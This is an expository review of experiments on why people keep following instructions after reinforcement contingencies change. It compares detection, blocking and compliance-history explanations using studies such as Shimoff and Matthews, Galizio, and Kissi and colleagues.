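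Rats follow no instructions, so brief exposure probably explains why they showed no effect of the schedules. The classic animal patterns come from far longer training. Ferster and Skinner's catalogue draws on about 70,000 hours of recordings and a quarter of a billion responses. The experimenters averaged the rats' response rates over all five presentations of each schedule, which may have hidden some late learning. Still, a human volunteer who shows no effect of a schedule after an hour may be doing no worse than a rat would.

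Four of the students did show the expected differences. One had written accurate descriptions of the schedules and kept revising them, and the other three had read that student's descriptions. Students who read inaccurate descriptions followed those instead. With so little exposure, only an accurate rule made anyone's behavior match the schedules.

### When inaccurate instructions lead to losses

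Galizio (1979), in *Contingency-Shaped and Rule-Governed Behavior*, made the consequences of following an inaccurate instruction much easier to notice. Volunteers could prevent losses of money by turning a handle, and each turn postponed the next loss. The task alternated between four conditions, each with its own label. Three labels indicated that a turn would postpone the loss by 10, 30 or 60 seconds, and the fourth indicated that no losses would occur. While the labels were accurate, volunteers turned the handle often under the 10-second label, less often under the 30- and 60-second labels, and seldom or never under the no-loss label.

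Galizio then made the labels inaccurate in two ways. In one phase, no losses occurred under any label, so turning the handle was pointless, but volunteers kept turning it at the rates the labels called for. In another phase, the 10-second interval applied under every label, so a volunteer who followed the 60-second label lost money repeatedly. Volunteers then stopped following the labels and turned the handle often enough to avoid the losses.

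The same people followed inaccurate instructions when doing so took only effort, and abandoned them when it lost them money. Avoidance tasks make it especially hard to come into contact with the actual schedule. A person who turns the handle every few seconds and loses nothing cannot tell whether the turning prevented a loss or no loss was coming. They could find out only by stopping, but someone who believes the label expects to lose money by stopping. In the phase with losses, people did not have to stop to discover that the label was wrong, because following it was enough to produce losses.

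Baumann and colleagues cite Galizio's work as evidence that people adjust more readily when the prevailing contingencies do not support following the rule. That work is hard to reconcile with the view that instructed behavior is insensitive by nature. But it does not show that only detection matters, because the losses both gave the volunteers information and punished them for following the labels. Galizio interpreted control by instructions as a product of past reinforcement, and on that view the losses weakened the volunteers' tendency to comply. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to give people the information without the punishment, for example by letting them watch someone else lose money under the 60-second label.

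### Descriptions and clearly different schedules

If instructions have most influence where consequences are hard to tell apart, they should lose influence where people can already distinguish the schedules. In an earlier study, Matthews, Catania and Shimoff (1985) had students write down how to earn points on ratio and interval schedules, and awarded extra points for particular answers to shape statements such as "press fast" or "press slowly." The students' pressing tended to follow these statements, even when the statements did not suit the schedules.

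Someone who presses steadily can hardly tell these schedules apart. Torgrud and Holborn (1990), in *The Effects of Verbal Performance Descriptions on Nonverbal Operant Responding*, examined what happens when the schedules already clearly control people's pressing. Shaping students' written descriptions to conflict with the schedules then had much less effect on how they pressed, and they could press in ways that didn't match their descriptions.

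This fits the detection explanation well, since it suggests that people rely on a description when the consequences give them little guidance. But these descriptions came from the students, under the influence of points, and an instruction from an experimenter may be harder to disregard. The result also bears on how long experiments should last. Hayes, Dixon and colleagues cite Torgrud and Holborn for the suggestion that a schedule may come to control people's behavior after extended exposure, and most experiments on instructions give people far less exposure than that.

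### Persistence after the change is obvious

Difficulty detecting the change should matter least when the old behavior clearly stops being reinforced. In Kissi and colleagues' matching-to-sample task, choosing the image that had always been correct suddenly earned nothing. Everyone who followed the original rule encountered this change on the next trial. Only two other images were available, so a person who tried both would soon have found the newly correct one. Some instructed people in tasks of this kind still persisted. They may have taken the first few failures for mistakes or bad luck, but that explanation becomes less plausible with each further failure.

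A defender of the detection explanation could reply that noticing a bad result is easier than learning what caused it. *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* describes an experiment in which people earned points by choosing between two responses. After a while, one of the responses began to produce a spaceship one time in five. Unless the person used a shield, the spaceship attacked and took a fifth of all their points, a loss too large to overlook. Most people gradually shifted to the safe response, and those who did not had failed to learn which response brought the attacks. The connection was easy to miss because the spaceship appeared a second and a half after the response and stayed for six seconds.

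This reply reconciles the explanation with some findings that seem to contradict it, but makes it harder to test, because any persistence after contact could then count as a failure to work out the contingency. Researchers need separate evidence of what people have worked out, and the simplest way to get it is to ask. When Shimoff and Matthews asked students, they often described the contingency correctly and still pressed in ways that did not fit it. Some of these cases may be harmless, since a student who knows that speed hardly matters on an interval schedule loses nothing by pressing fast. But when persistence costs people money and they can say what would earn more, difficulty of detection is no longer a plausible reason for it.

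Podlesnik and Chase tested the effect of instructions when there was no change in schedule to detect. Six students solved simple addition problems for points on a variable-interval schedule averaging 30 seconds. Three of them had learned the task with minimal instructions. The other three received complete instructions, including a response rate copied from a matched student in the first group. Once everyone was working steadily, the experimenters played a television comedy of the student's choice beside the computer. The comedy competed for attention, but the schedule stayed the same. The fully instructed students' response rates held up better than their partners' in 14 of 15 sessions.

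Podlesnik and Chase suggest that instructed behavior may be stronger, perhaps because people have a long history of reward for following instructions. The experiment was very small, and the instruction about pace stayed on the screen while the comedy played, so the students had a constant reminder, which their partners did not have. The reminder may have kept them working, but a failure to notice a new contingency could not have, because there was no new contingency.

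## Do instructions weaken the effect of consequences that people do meet?

If people persist only because they miss the change in reinforcement, anyone who met the new consequences would adjust to them, with or without an instruction. Shimoff and Matthews concluded instead that insensitivity is "a basic behavioral phenomenon" rather than a by-product of failing to make contact with the new consequences. They thought that the more an instruction influences a behavior, the less the behavior's other consequences influence it.

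### A defining property

Shimoff and Matthews called insensitivity a defining property of instructional control. Taken literally, this makes it true by definition that behavior under instructional control is insensitive. The instruction is in control if the student fails to adjust and stops being in control if the student adjusts. Because no result could count against the claim, no result can support it.

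Defining instructional control by insensitivity also affects how one describes people who received no instructions. In one of Shimoff and Matthews's experiments, a button on a ratio schedule alternated every minute with a button on an interval schedule, and the experimenters shaped the pressing of seven students. Only two of the seven clearly came to press faster on the ratio button, and a third showed some sign of it in the last ten minutes. Shimoff and Matthews suggested that the insensitive students might have been silently instructing themselves, and admitted that this was "entirely post hoc and speculative." If insensitivity defined instructional control, they would not have needed to speculate, because the students' insensitivity would itself mean that some instruction controlled them.

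A later experiment raises the same problem. In *Searching for the variables that control human rule-governed "insensitivity"*, some people received a rule that was inaccurate from the start, and only about half of them behaved as it prescribed. Yet all of them were mostly insensitive when the contingencies changed, so people can evidently be insensitive without following the experimenter's rule.

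Shimoff and Matthews illustrated their view with Skinner's blacksmith, but their version of the story fits the detection explanation better. Their apprentice keeps pumping in another room after the fire has gone out, and so has no contact with the results. The story would illustrate the stronger claim only if the apprentice watched the fire die and kept pumping.

To be testable, the claim must define an instruction by what the experimenter says or shows, not by what the student does later. It must also compare students who have had equal contact with the changed consequences. Suppose two students have earned points equally often by pressing sooner than the old requirement allowed, but only one received an instruction. If the claim is right, the instructed student will be less likely to speed up, or will take longer to do so. If the only problem is meeting and noticing the change, the two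 students should be equally likely to adjust.

The claim should also specify which behavior and which consequence it concerns. Shimoff and Matthews themselves warned against calling a person, or a whole class of behavior, sensitive or insensitive. They cited a 1979 experiment by Bradshaw, Szabadi, Bevan and Ruddle in which instructed people could press for points on two schedules. The participants' overall rate of pressing stayed high and roughly constant while their total earnings varied, but they did change how they divided their presses between the schedules. The points therefore still affected their choice of schedule, even if the instructions weakened the points' effect on how fast they pressed.

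### Removing the low-rate requirement

In most earlier demonstrations of insensitivity, instructed people had pressed quickly, and fast pressing can prevent contact with the consequences. A student who never pauses cannot discover that, on an interval schedule, presses after a pause are more likely to earn a point. Shimoff and Matthews therefore ran two experiments with a low-rate requirement to find out whether slow pressing could be insensitive too. One was the slow-pressing experiment on a ratio schedule, in which faster pressing could almost quadruple a student's earnings. The other used an interval schedule, on which faster pressing earned little more.

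In the interval experiment, eleven students learned by shaping, and ten read the instruction to press slowly and watched a demonstration. Points became available every 15 seconds on average, and a press collected a point only if it followed a three-second pause. Ten minutes into a later session, usually the third, the experimenters removed the pause requirement without signaling the change and recorded the remaining 40 minutes. They brought some students back for further sessions.

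Six of the 11 shaped students sped up, as did four of the ten instructed students, one of them only in the next session. Of the other five shaped students, three had pressed so slowly that a typical session included only one or two presses that came too early, so they had almost no contact with the requirement or its removal. Another slowed down slightly. The fifth sped up briefly and then slowed again, and an experimenter watching through a one-way window thought this student was asleep for part of some sessions.

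Shimoff and Matthews considered the interval experiment a strict test of sensitivity because students had so little to gain by speeding up that even a weak instruction might keep them slow. But the small gain also makes the result hard to interpret, because it is unclear which consequence would make anyone press faster. Some of the shaped students may have sped up only because nothing stopped them.

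In the ratio experiment, by contrast, persistence was expensive. Five instructed students never sped up, and the experimenters observed four of them for another 50-minute session, for a total of 75 minutes on the new schedule. Each of the four lost about 11 cents a minute, or roughly $8 in all.

Shimoff, Catania and Matthews (1981) later published experiments of the same design in a journal. The totals that Podlesnik and Chase give for that paper differ from those in the Army report.

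| Students who sped up | Shaped | Instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Interval experiment, 1980 report | 6 of 11 | 4 of 10 |
| Ratio experiment, 1980 report | 4 of 6 | 3 of 8 |
| Both experiments, 1980 report | 10 of 17 (59%) | 7 of 18 (39%) |
| Both schedules, 1981 paper | 10 of 13 (77%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The instructed students did about equally well in the 1980 and 1981 versions, but the shaped students look much more sensitive in the 1981 version. If instructions made no difference, the shaped students would still come out ahead by chance by at least as much as in the 1980 totals about one time in five, and by at least as much as in the 1981 totals about one time in 24.

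The later paper has four fewer shaped cases but the same number of successes. It may have left out the three students who pressed too slowly to make contact and the one who seemed to be asleep, which would turn 10 of 17 into 10 of 13. This is a guess, and the match could be a coincidence. Excluding people who had no contact would be reasonable if the same rule applied to both groups, but excluding only shaped students would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

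The two groups in the ratio experiment differed more clearly in how quickly they adjusted than in how many eventually did. The four students who adjusted fastest had all learned by shaping, which would happen about one time in 67 if instructions had no effect. This comparison is somewhat weaker evidence if it is chosen after the results are known, but it supports the more modest claim that instructions delay adjustment.

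### How much contact the students had

The strong claim depends on the students who met the new contingency and still did not change how they responded. Shimoff and Matthews say that most of the instructed students who persisted had met the new contingency, and Shimoff, Catania and Matthews say the same of the students in the 1981 paper. If that is right, these students persisted even though their own presses had produced evidence of the change.

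People who met the new contingency may still have had little evidence of it. Shimoff and Matthews give no minimum number of early presses, though they evidently did not count one or two in a session as contact. A student in the ratio experiment who kept pressing about every four seconds for the 25 minutes left after the change would have made about 375 presses and earned about 94 points. If 20 of those presses came early, about five of them would have earned a point. The student would have met the new contingency five times, but those points would have looked exactly like the other 89.

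When a shaped student started to speed up, by contrast, each increase in speed produced more early presses, which earned more points and made the advantage of speed more obvious. By the end of the session, this student might have earned a hundred points or more from presses that would previously have earned nothing. Both students made contact, but the shaped student made far more, partly as a result of adjusting. The testable version of the claim requires equal contact, which neither experiment provided.

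An experimenter with a record of every press could come closer to an answer by comparing how fast instructed and shaped students were pressing after each student had earned the same number of points from early presses, such as five or ten. If the instructed students were still slower, they would have responded less to similar evidence.

Hayes, Brownstein and colleagues (1986) gave students more varied contact with the consequences of pressing. They paired one light with the instruction "Go Fast" and another with "Go Slow," and for some students the two lights alternated every minute. A student who obeyed the lights would press quickly and slowly by turns and could find out what each speed earned. After the experimenters withdrew the lights, some students kept pressing in line with the instructions, even though they had met consequences that would have led uninstructed students to press differently.

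This is better evidence of persistence despite contact than the low-rate experiments provide, though the persistence occurred only sometimes. Hayes and colleagues proposed that stating a rule adds other consequences, for following it or breaking it, which compete with the points, rather than concluding that the points had lost their effect. Persistence alone does not show whether an instruction weakens the effect of the points or adds consequences that compete with them.

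The experiment in which Shimoff and Matthews had students write down their guesses suggests that consequences can still affect how instructed students behave. The students pressed two buttons on alternating ratio and interval schedules, and for some of them the experimenters added a small penalty, taking away a point for every 50th press. All three instructed students known to have faced the penalty then pressed at different speeds on the two schedules. One of them had described the schedules correctly from the first session. This student's speeds had stopped differing by the third session, differed again under the penalty, and became alike again when it ended.

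The charge made it worthwhile to press more slowly. On an interval schedule averaging 20 seconds, two presses a second earn about 2.9 points a minute, but the charge deducts 2.4 of them. One press every two seconds earns about 2.7 points, and the charge deducts only 0.6, so slowing down raises net earnings from about half a point a minute to just over two. Without the charge, the student who understood the schedules had almost nothing to gain by slowing down. As with the losses in Galizio's experiment, making the consequences larger was enough to restore their control over behavior.

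Podlesnik and Chase suggest that instructed behavior may also persist after contact because it is stronger. They borrow an analogy with momentum from Nevin, Mandell and Atak, who compared the rate of a response to the velocity of an object and the rate of reinforcement to its mass. The same opposing force slows a heavy object less than a light one, and a disruption likewise slows behavior less when that behavior has earned frequent rewards. In one experiment by Mace and co-workers, adults with intellectual disabilities sorted dinnerware of different colors, and playing a video slowed their sorting less for the color that had earned more frequent rewards.

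Podlesnik and Chase suggest that instructions may give behavior extra mass of this kind, which would explain why a television comedy slowed their instructed students less. If so, instructed behavior should resist every sort of disruption, not only changes in reinforcement. However, their results come from only six students. They recruited 24, but 14 failed to learn a preliminary task and four worked steadily through the comedy.

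### Telling students to solve a problem

If instruction itself caused insensitivity, the content of the instructions should matter little. Shimoff and Matthews tested this with three more students, on the ratio schedule with a low-rate requirement. They changed the standard instructions to present the task as a problem of working out how to earn the most points. In the second session, the required pause switched between four seconds and one second every 12 minutes.

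| Required pause | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four seconds | 177 presses, 16 points | 174 presses, 22 points | 126 presses, 17 points |
| One second | 314 presses, 32 points | 225 presses, 43 points | 293 presses, 50 points |
| Four seconds | 349 presses, 17 points | 128 presses, 26 points | 197 presses, 21 points |
| One second | 220 presses, 39 points | 255 presses, 56 points | 338 presses, 79 points |

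Students 2 and 3 pressed faster whenever the required pause fell to one second and slower when it returned to four. Student 1 sped up at the first change but pressed even faster when the longer pause returned, then slowed down when fast pressing would have earned more. No student came close to the best possible score of about 180 points, which a press every second for 12 minutes would have earned. Student 3's best result was less than half that.

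The scores in the first row suggest why these students adjusted. Each press that met the requirement had a one-in-four chance of earning a point, so Student 3's 17 points imply that about 68 of the 126 presses came after a long enough pause and about 58 came too early. By the same reasoning, about half of Student 2's presses and nearly two-thirds of Student 1's were too early. When the requirement fell to one second, many presses that the students were already making began to earn points. A student who had been carefully pressing every four seconds would not have seen this change.

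The problem-solving instruction may therefore have worked by making the students vary their pressing, which is also how Joyce and Chase interpreted the effect of telling people to respond variably. Or it may have worked because students told to find the most profitable way of pressing had to adjust to the points in order to obey. Either way, the result suggests that people can follow an experimenter's instructions and remain sensitive to consequences, depending on what they are told to do.

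With three students and no comparison group, this evidence is only suggestive. The requirement also changed three times in one session, instead of once as in the ratio experiment, which gave the students more opportunities to notice. Shimoff and Matthews do not say whether these students also read the instruction to press slowly. If the students did not, they may have adjusted because that restriction was missing, not because they were asked to solve a problem.

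All the students in the two low-rate experiments had read "Your task is to earn as many points as you can," but this general encouragement was not enough to make most of the instructed students adjust. They had apparently learned how to earn points from the instruction "You must press slowly." The problem-solving instruction gave the same goal but did not specify a method.

A more limited addition to an instruction can sometimes make people more sensitive to a change in the schedule. *Schedule sensitivity of instructed human operant behavior*, a thesis from the University of Ottawa, describes four experiments on a schedule that alternated between requiring 18 presses and requiring a six-second pause. Two of the experiments included a warning to some students that "conditions may change at any time," and in one of the two, the warning made them more sensitive to a later change. A person who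 expects a change has a reason to try something different now and then, and may be quicker to attribute a missing point to the schedule than to bad luck. The warning may also have made the original instruction seem less binding.

### Blocking

The blocking account proposes a more specific way that instructions might weaken the effect of consequences. In blocking, a familiar result in animal learning, a rat first learns that a tone comes before food. If an experimenter then presents a light together with the tone before the food, the rat learns little about the light. The tone already predicts the food, so the light adds no information.

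On the blocking account, an instruction has the same role as the tone. A student arrives with long experience of instructions that turned out to be correct. When the experimenter says "Go Fast" and fast pressing earns points, the instruction has already predicted the result. The student therefore learns little about other features of the situation that predict points, such as a signal showing which part of an alternating schedule is in force, even after meeting the consequences many times. Those features then have no influence on the student's behavior later, when it ought to depend on them.

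The experimenters who proposed this account had undergraduates press computer keys to move a cursor through a grid, on an alternating schedule like the one in the Ottawa thesis. Most students who read "Go Fast" or "Go Slow" pressed at that speed throughout, although each speed suited only one part of the schedule. The experimenters then increased the size of the rewards and attached social consequences to moving the cursor effectively. Neither change made the students much more sensitive to the schedule.

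In a second experiment, students who had complied with the instructions worked on the same schedule without them. When the experimenters brought the instructions back, few of these students became insensitive again. Blocking predicts this, because an instruction that comes first prevents learning about the schedule, but once the schedule controls behavior, it is hard to block.

However, the detection explanation predicts much the same pattern. Students who have worked without instructions have tried both speeds and know what each one earns, so an instruction to go fast can no longer keep them from finding out. Removing the instructions also showed them that they could do the task without obeying anyone. Even the failure of larger rewards is weaker evidence than it seems, because students who pressed quickly without stopping earned nothing in the part of the schedule that required a six-second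 pause, so increasing the reward there should not affect them.

Blocking also fits some kinds of insensitivity better than others. It concerns learning about cues, and an alternating schedule has signals that a student could learn to use. But in the low-rate experiments no signal accompanied the change, so the only cues were the points and their timing. Blocking could explain the insensitivity there only if a student's failure to respond to the points counted as a failure to learn about a cue.

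If blocking is the main cause of insensitivity, accurate instructions should also produce more insensitivity than inaccurate ones, at least among people who sometimes depart from the instruction and see the results. A tone blocks learning about a light only if it predicts the food about as well as the light does. "Go Fast" is a poor predictor on an alternating schedule because fast pressing fails in one of its two parts, and the signals for the two parts would supply the missing information. An instruction to go fast in one part and slowly in the other leaves much less to learn.

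There is also some doubt about how easily blocking occurs when people press keys for points. Bergen (2009), in *Experimental analysis of blocking in human operant behaviour*, tried to produce it in four experiments with psychology students, using colored stimuli on a screen. Two of the experiments were nearly identical except that the colors swapped roles, and only one gave a statistically significant result. Of the other two, one showed no blocking in key pressing and the other showed a large effect. Bergen attributed the large effect to a heavy loss of points for pressing at the wrong time, and believed the experiment was the first demonstration of its kind with people.

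Blocking is so hard to produce in the laboratory that it seems an unlikely cause of an effect as common as insensitivity to instructed contingencies. But an instruction may block learning more effectively than a colored square does, since the students had learned what the colors meant only during the experiment and had been following instructions all their lives. Bergen also found signs of blocking in the students' verbal responses in an experiment where their key pressing showed none, so blocking may affect what people can say about a schedule more readily than how they press.

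## Do people persist because they were rewarded in the past for doing as told?

Hayes and colleagues proposed that stating a rule adds consequences that compete with the points. According to the compliance-history explanation, those consequences would get their force from past rewards for following instructions, which is learned behavior. Other people have rewarded it, and most instructions also work. For example, a cake made by following the recipe usually rises. By the time a student enters a laboratory, this history covers many thousands of instructions.

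On this view, the schedule still affects behavior, but it competes with a second contingency. Pressing earns points, while doing as told brings approval, freedom from criticism and the success that usually follows good advice. At the start of Shimoff and Matthews's slow-pressing experiment, both contingencies favored slow pressing. Once the required pause became shorter, the points favored pressing faster, but the history of compliance still favored pressing slowly. The student's behavior should have followed whichever was stronger.

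On this explanation, following an instruction has a value that people can weigh against the money it loses them. The four instructed students whom Shimoff and Matthews observed for an extra session gave up about 11 cents a minute by pressing slowly. If they knew what they were losing, following the instruction must have been worth at least that much to them, and a larger loss might have led them to stop. Galizio's volunteers did stop following instructions once doing so lost them money. But losses are also easy to notice, so separating this explanation from the detection explanation requires a different kind of evidence.

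Psychologists distinguish two ways in which a history of reward can keep people following instructions. Pliance is following an instruction because other people have rewarded compliance or punished disobedience. Tracking is following an instruction because instructions of that kind have proved accurate. In *Examining the Moderating Impact of Plys and Tracks on the Insensitivity Effect*, Kissi, Hughes and colleagues illustrate pliance with a student who works hard for exams because their parents have promised a new phone. Someone who avoids mushrooms with red and white spots after hearing that they cause sickness is tracking.

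A person's reason for following an instruction matters when the instruction stops working. If they follow it because it has been accurate, they should lose confidence in it as the failures accumulate. But those failures give them no such reason to stop if they follow it because the speaker wants them to, since the speaker may still want the same thing.

### When the lights went off

The best evidence for a competing contingency comes from an experiment by Hayes, Brownstein and colleagues (1986) that used "Go Fast" and "Go Slow" lights. The lights did not follow the schedule, which alternated between requiring 18 presses and requiring a six-second pause. A student who obeyed alternating lights therefore pressed at the wrong speed for part of the session.

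Four students obeyed the alternating lights for a whole session, and their pressing during that session showed no sign that the schedule influenced them. When the experimenters turned the lights off, the four immediately began to press quickly in the part of the schedule that required many presses and slowly in the part that required a pause.

The four students changed so quickly that they must have learned how the schedule worked while they were obeying the lights. Otherwise, they would have needed time to try both speeds in both parts. Their behavior also counts against the idea that an instruction does lasting damage to the control that consequences have, because the schedule controlled their behavior as soon as the instruction was gone. It is also hard to reconcile with the blocking account, since the students had learned enough about the signals for the two parts of the schedule to use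 them.

Other students saw a single light that signaled one pressing speed throughout, which suited only one part of the schedule. Turning off the light did not help them adjust. The compliance-history explanation can account for this only with some help from the detection explanation. Turning off the light removed the competing contingency, but these students had never tried the other speed, so the schedule could not reinforce it. To adjust, a person apparently needs both to have experienced the consequences and to be free of the instruction.

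Four people is a small number, and some of the other students who had seen alternating lights kept pressing as the lights had directed. Students may also take the turning off of a light to mean that they can now do as they like. If so, they had still known about the schedule and held back, but it would be unclear whether they did so because of a long history of obedience or because they wanted to please this particular experimenter.

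If the four students learned the schedule early in the session, they were probably not tracking, because they would have seen that the lights were often wrong and had no reason to keep treating them as good advice. Pliance fits better, since the experimenter evidently still wanted them to obey. But the students may have worked out the schedule only toward the end, in which case they followed the lights for just a few minutes after discovering that the advice was poor.

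### Requests and advice

Kissi and colleagues used their matching-to-sample task to compare the two kinds of instruction directly. For the first three blocks of 20 trials, participants earned a point by choosing the image most like the sample. For the next three blocks, they earned a point by choosing the image least like it and lost a point for any other choice.

One group read an instruction meant to produce pliance, which began "I want you to select the symbol that is most-like" the one at the top. The researcher also told them to expect a check on their performance. A second group read an instruction meant to produce tracking: "In order to gain points, select the symbol that is most-like" the one at the top. A third group received no such instruction. The table gives the number of people in each group who still chose the old image on more than a third of the trials, more often than chance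 would produce.

| Group | First block after the reversal | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told what the researcher wanted | 13 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Told how to gain points | 12 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Not instructed | 7 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 3 of 13 |

The three groups did not differ reliably right after the reversal. Later, half of the people who had been following advice gave it up, while nearly everyone who had been following a request carried on. The distinction between tracking and pliance predicts this pattern. When Kissi and colleagues asked why people had chosen the old image, ten of those who had read the request said they usually did so because they had been told to, compared with five of those who had read the advice.

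The computer repeated each instruction before every block, including the blocks after the reversal. By then the advice was false, because choosing the most similar image lost points, but the request was still a true statement of what the researcher wanted. People in the first group may therefore have understood the new contingency and decided that the points didn't matter, especially as they could not exchange them for money. If so, their behavior was a sensible response to the request, even though it was insensitive to the points.

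The experiment does not show which feature of the request mattered. The request was more forceful than the advice, and it also mentioned monitoring, which raises the question of social demand. Kissi and colleagues found only four earlier experiments that compared the two kinds of instruction, with mixed results. Two found that "you must" produced more persistence than "you might consider." The other two examined students with high and low levels of depressed mood. One found no difference between requests and advice, and the other found that requests produced persistence only in the students with more depressed mood.

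We also learn little about anyone's past from a difference in wording. The researchers assumed that people have a long history of being rewarded for obeying requests, and used the request to invoke that history. To test whether the history matters, an experimenter has to change it.

### Giving instructions a track record

The simplest way to test this is to vary how often instructions are right and see whether people go on following them. In one experiment, people received instructions about which of two keys to press for points. For some, the instructions were never right at first, then right half the time, then always right. Others had the reverse order. For two further groups, accuracy varied between 40% and 60%. How often people followed the instructions corresponded closely to how often the instructions were right.

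With two keys, an instruction that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because a person can earn every point by doing the opposite. An instruction that is right half of the time is useless. People stopped obeying the instruction that was always wrong, which they would not have done if a lifetime of obedience controlled them regardless of what happened in the laboratory. They evidently learned within a session how much to trust the instructions.

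A later choice experiment also varied the share of correct choices that earned a reward. Some people earned a reward for every correct choice, while others earned one only for every second or every third. The accuracy of the instructions changed in steps from 0% to 100% and back, or from 100% to 0% and back. When every correct choice earned a reward, people followed accurate instructions and disobeyed inaccurate ones, as a theory based on reinforcement would predict. When rewards came less often, people's behavior became insensitive to the accuracy of the instructions.

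The compliance-history explanation accounts for this easily. On this view, only frequent rewards in the laboratory were strong enough to override an old habit of obedience. The habit itself may be durable because people are not praised for every instruction they follow. Once rewards stop, behavior that was rewarded only some of the time usually lasts longer than behavior that was rewarded every time.

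But infrequent rewards also make it harder to tell whether an instruction is wrong. Suppose an instruction has been right half of the time, at random, and then stops being right at all. If every correct choice is rewarded, a run of four unrewarded choices would have had only about a 6% probability before the change. If only every third correct choice is rewarded, even a run of nine would have had a probability of about 9%. A person would therefore need roughly twice as many failures to suspect that the instruction had stopped working. The experiment shows that how people respond to instructions depends on the rewards, but not whether infrequent rewards left people obedient or merely uncertain.

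Fox and Kyonka found in *Searching for the variables that control human rule-governed "insensitivity"* that an instruction's accuracy had less effect. When the first rule was accurate, everyone behaved as it prescribed, and nearly all of them later failed to adjust when the contingencies changed. People were less likely to follow an inaccurate first rule, as would be expected if past reinforcement matters, but they were not noticeably better at adjusting.

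This makes it hard to explain all insensitivity by compliance history. Obedience to the inaccurate rule can hardly explain why people who did not follow it failed to adjust. They may have made up their own rules or been unable to detect the changes. Compliance history better explains why people keep doing the specific thing they were told to do.

### Ten rewarded trials or a hundred

An experimenter can also vary how long an instruction works before it fails. In *Persistent Rule-Following in the Face of Reversed Reinforcement Contingencies*, Harte, Barnes-Holmes and colleagues (2017) gave students in Belgium a matching task with random shapes. At first, choosing the shape least like the sample earned a point. Then, without warning, choosing the shape most like the sample earned a point, and the old choice lost one. The reversal came after 10 trials in the first experiment and after 100 in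 the second, and both continued for 50 more trials.

Some students received a direct rule to choose the shape least like the sample. Others received the same rule with the unfamiliar word "beda" in place of "least like." They had worked out its meaning beforehand in a puzzle where one foreign word meant "least like," a second was its opposite, and "beda" was the opposite of the second. The second experiment added a control group with no rule. The table shows how many of the last 50 choices, on average, still followed the original rule.

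| Instruction | Reversal after 10 trials | Reversal after 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rule | 19.8 | 31.1 |
| Rule containing "beda" | 17.6 | 19.3 |
| No rule | Not tested | 7.9 |

Each old choice visibly lost the student a point, so nobody in this task could miss the consequences. Even so, students with a direct rule made about 11 more of those choices when the rule had worked for 100 trials than when it had worked for 10. Harte and colleagues did not randomly assign students to the two experiments, but a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 35. The gap suggests that a longer record of success makes an instruction harder to abandon.

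Longer practice earned the students more points for the same choice, but the direct rule must have contributed something to this effect, because many rewards for a choice were evidently not enough to make people persist in it for long. The control group also had 100 trials before the reversal, and the members whom the experimenters kept in the analysis had chosen correctly on at least 80 of them. After the reversal, they made only about 8 old choices.

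But that comparison makes the explanation look better supported than it is. Harte and colleagues dropped 12 of the 25 people in the control group, mostly or entirely because they had not learned the task well enough, and the 13 who remained were probably quick to learn from consequences. Harte and colleagues also did not assign people to the group at random.

The direction of the reversal may have helped the control group as well. In the experiment by Kissi and colleagues, 12 of the 13 uninstructed people chose the most similar image on the very first trial, before they had earned or lost anything. People seem to match like with like by default, perhaps because school and everyday life have rewarded it so often. Harte and colleagues' uninstructed students had to learn to go against this habit, and none of them got eight of the first ten trials right. The reversal then brought them back to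 what they would have done anyway. In Kissi and colleagues' task, the reversal went against the habit, and over half of the uninstructed people persisted through the first block. A lifelong history of reward can therefore favor a particular response as well as obedience, and an experimenter who does not allow for this may mistake one for the other.

Past rewards have a harder time explaining the results for students who received the rule with "beda". These students too had succeeded with their rule over 100 trials, yet they persisted barely more than students who had done so over only 10. If persistence depended only on rewards for following a rule, the extra trials should have increased it equally under both rules.

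In the second experiment, the experimenters excluded 46 of the 76 people in this group, compared with 5 of the 39 given the direct rule, mainly because many students failed to apply the puzzle to the task. Those who remained may have been unusually good at reasoning, and so quicker to see that the rule had failed. Harte and colleagues point out that the first experiment had a similar imbalance but no difference in persistence, so the imbalance cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that people give up a rule more readily when they have only recently worked out what it means, and that this matters most when they have become certain the rule is right. They say they arrived at this interpretation after seeing the results.

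In follow-up experiments, the team varied students' experience with the unfamiliar word. *Exploring the Impact of Coherence (Through the Presence versus Absence of Feedback)*, by Harte, Barnes-Holmes and colleagues, describes one in which some students had 120 opportunities to work out the word's meaning and others had 8. Those with more practice generally persisted longer with the rule. In another, students who were told whether they had the meaning right persisted longer than students who received no feedback. The newest pair of experiments combined the two variables. Feedback made a significant difference after 32 practice trials but not after 160, perhaps because people who have practiced a lot no longer need confirmation that they are right.

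These follow-ups have an advantage over the comparison between 10 and 100 trials because the experimenters deliberately created the different histories and compared groups within one experiment. But they varied how well people knew a word in the instruction, which is only indirectly related to a history of reward for obedience. A person might keep following a familiar rule because they are confident it is correct, which is closer to tracking than to pliance.

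### Choosing between two instructions

Everyday instructions often conflict. Ruiz Méndez (2024), in *Toward a Procedure to Study Rule-Governed Choice*, imagines a child whose mother says to wear a scarf at school and whose friend says that nobody in a silly scarf may sit with them. If rule-following is learned behavior, the child should follow whichever instruction has the more rewarding history. When there is only one instruction, differences in history may stay hidden because people do as it says.

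Ruiz Méndez set up such a conflict with eight students in Mexico, who clicked on two treasure chests on a screen for small sums of money. For example, one rule was to click the left chest when a circle was red, and the other was to click the right chest when it was blue. The procedure relies on what Cerutti called instructed discrimination in a 1989 theory of rule-governed behavior. The instruction makes the circle's color affect clicking, much as telling someone to open the door when the bell rings makes the bell affect when they open it.

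Following one rule made money available every 10 seconds on average, and following the other every 60 seconds. Each color stayed on for a minute at a time, and the students earned nothing in a third of the minutes under the rule that paid less often. They still followed both rules almost perfectly, and all eight could repeat the rules without a mistake.

In the test, the circle flickered between red and blue too fast to keep up with, and neither chest gave a reward. Six of the eight students clicked more on the chest that went with the richer rule, and the other two showed almost no preference. On average, about 70% of clicks went to the richer side. When the circle disappeared, the students showed no consistent preference, so they had not simply come to like one side of the screen.

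Rewards for following a rule thus seem to affect how people choose between rules, even when they made no visible difference beforehand. But Ruiz Méndez repeated the experiment with eight new students who received no rules, and seven also preferred the richer side, giving it about 82% of their clicks. The first group may therefore have been choosing between two colors with different payoffs, without thinking about the rules. Ruiz Méndez leaves both possibilities open and suggests asking students to think aloud during the test.

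If the instructions had made the full history of rewards affect the choice, the instructed students should have preferred the richer side at least as strongly as the second group, but their preference was weaker. Following both rules so faithfully might have made the difference in payoff matter less to them. With only eight people in each group, the result might also be due to chance.

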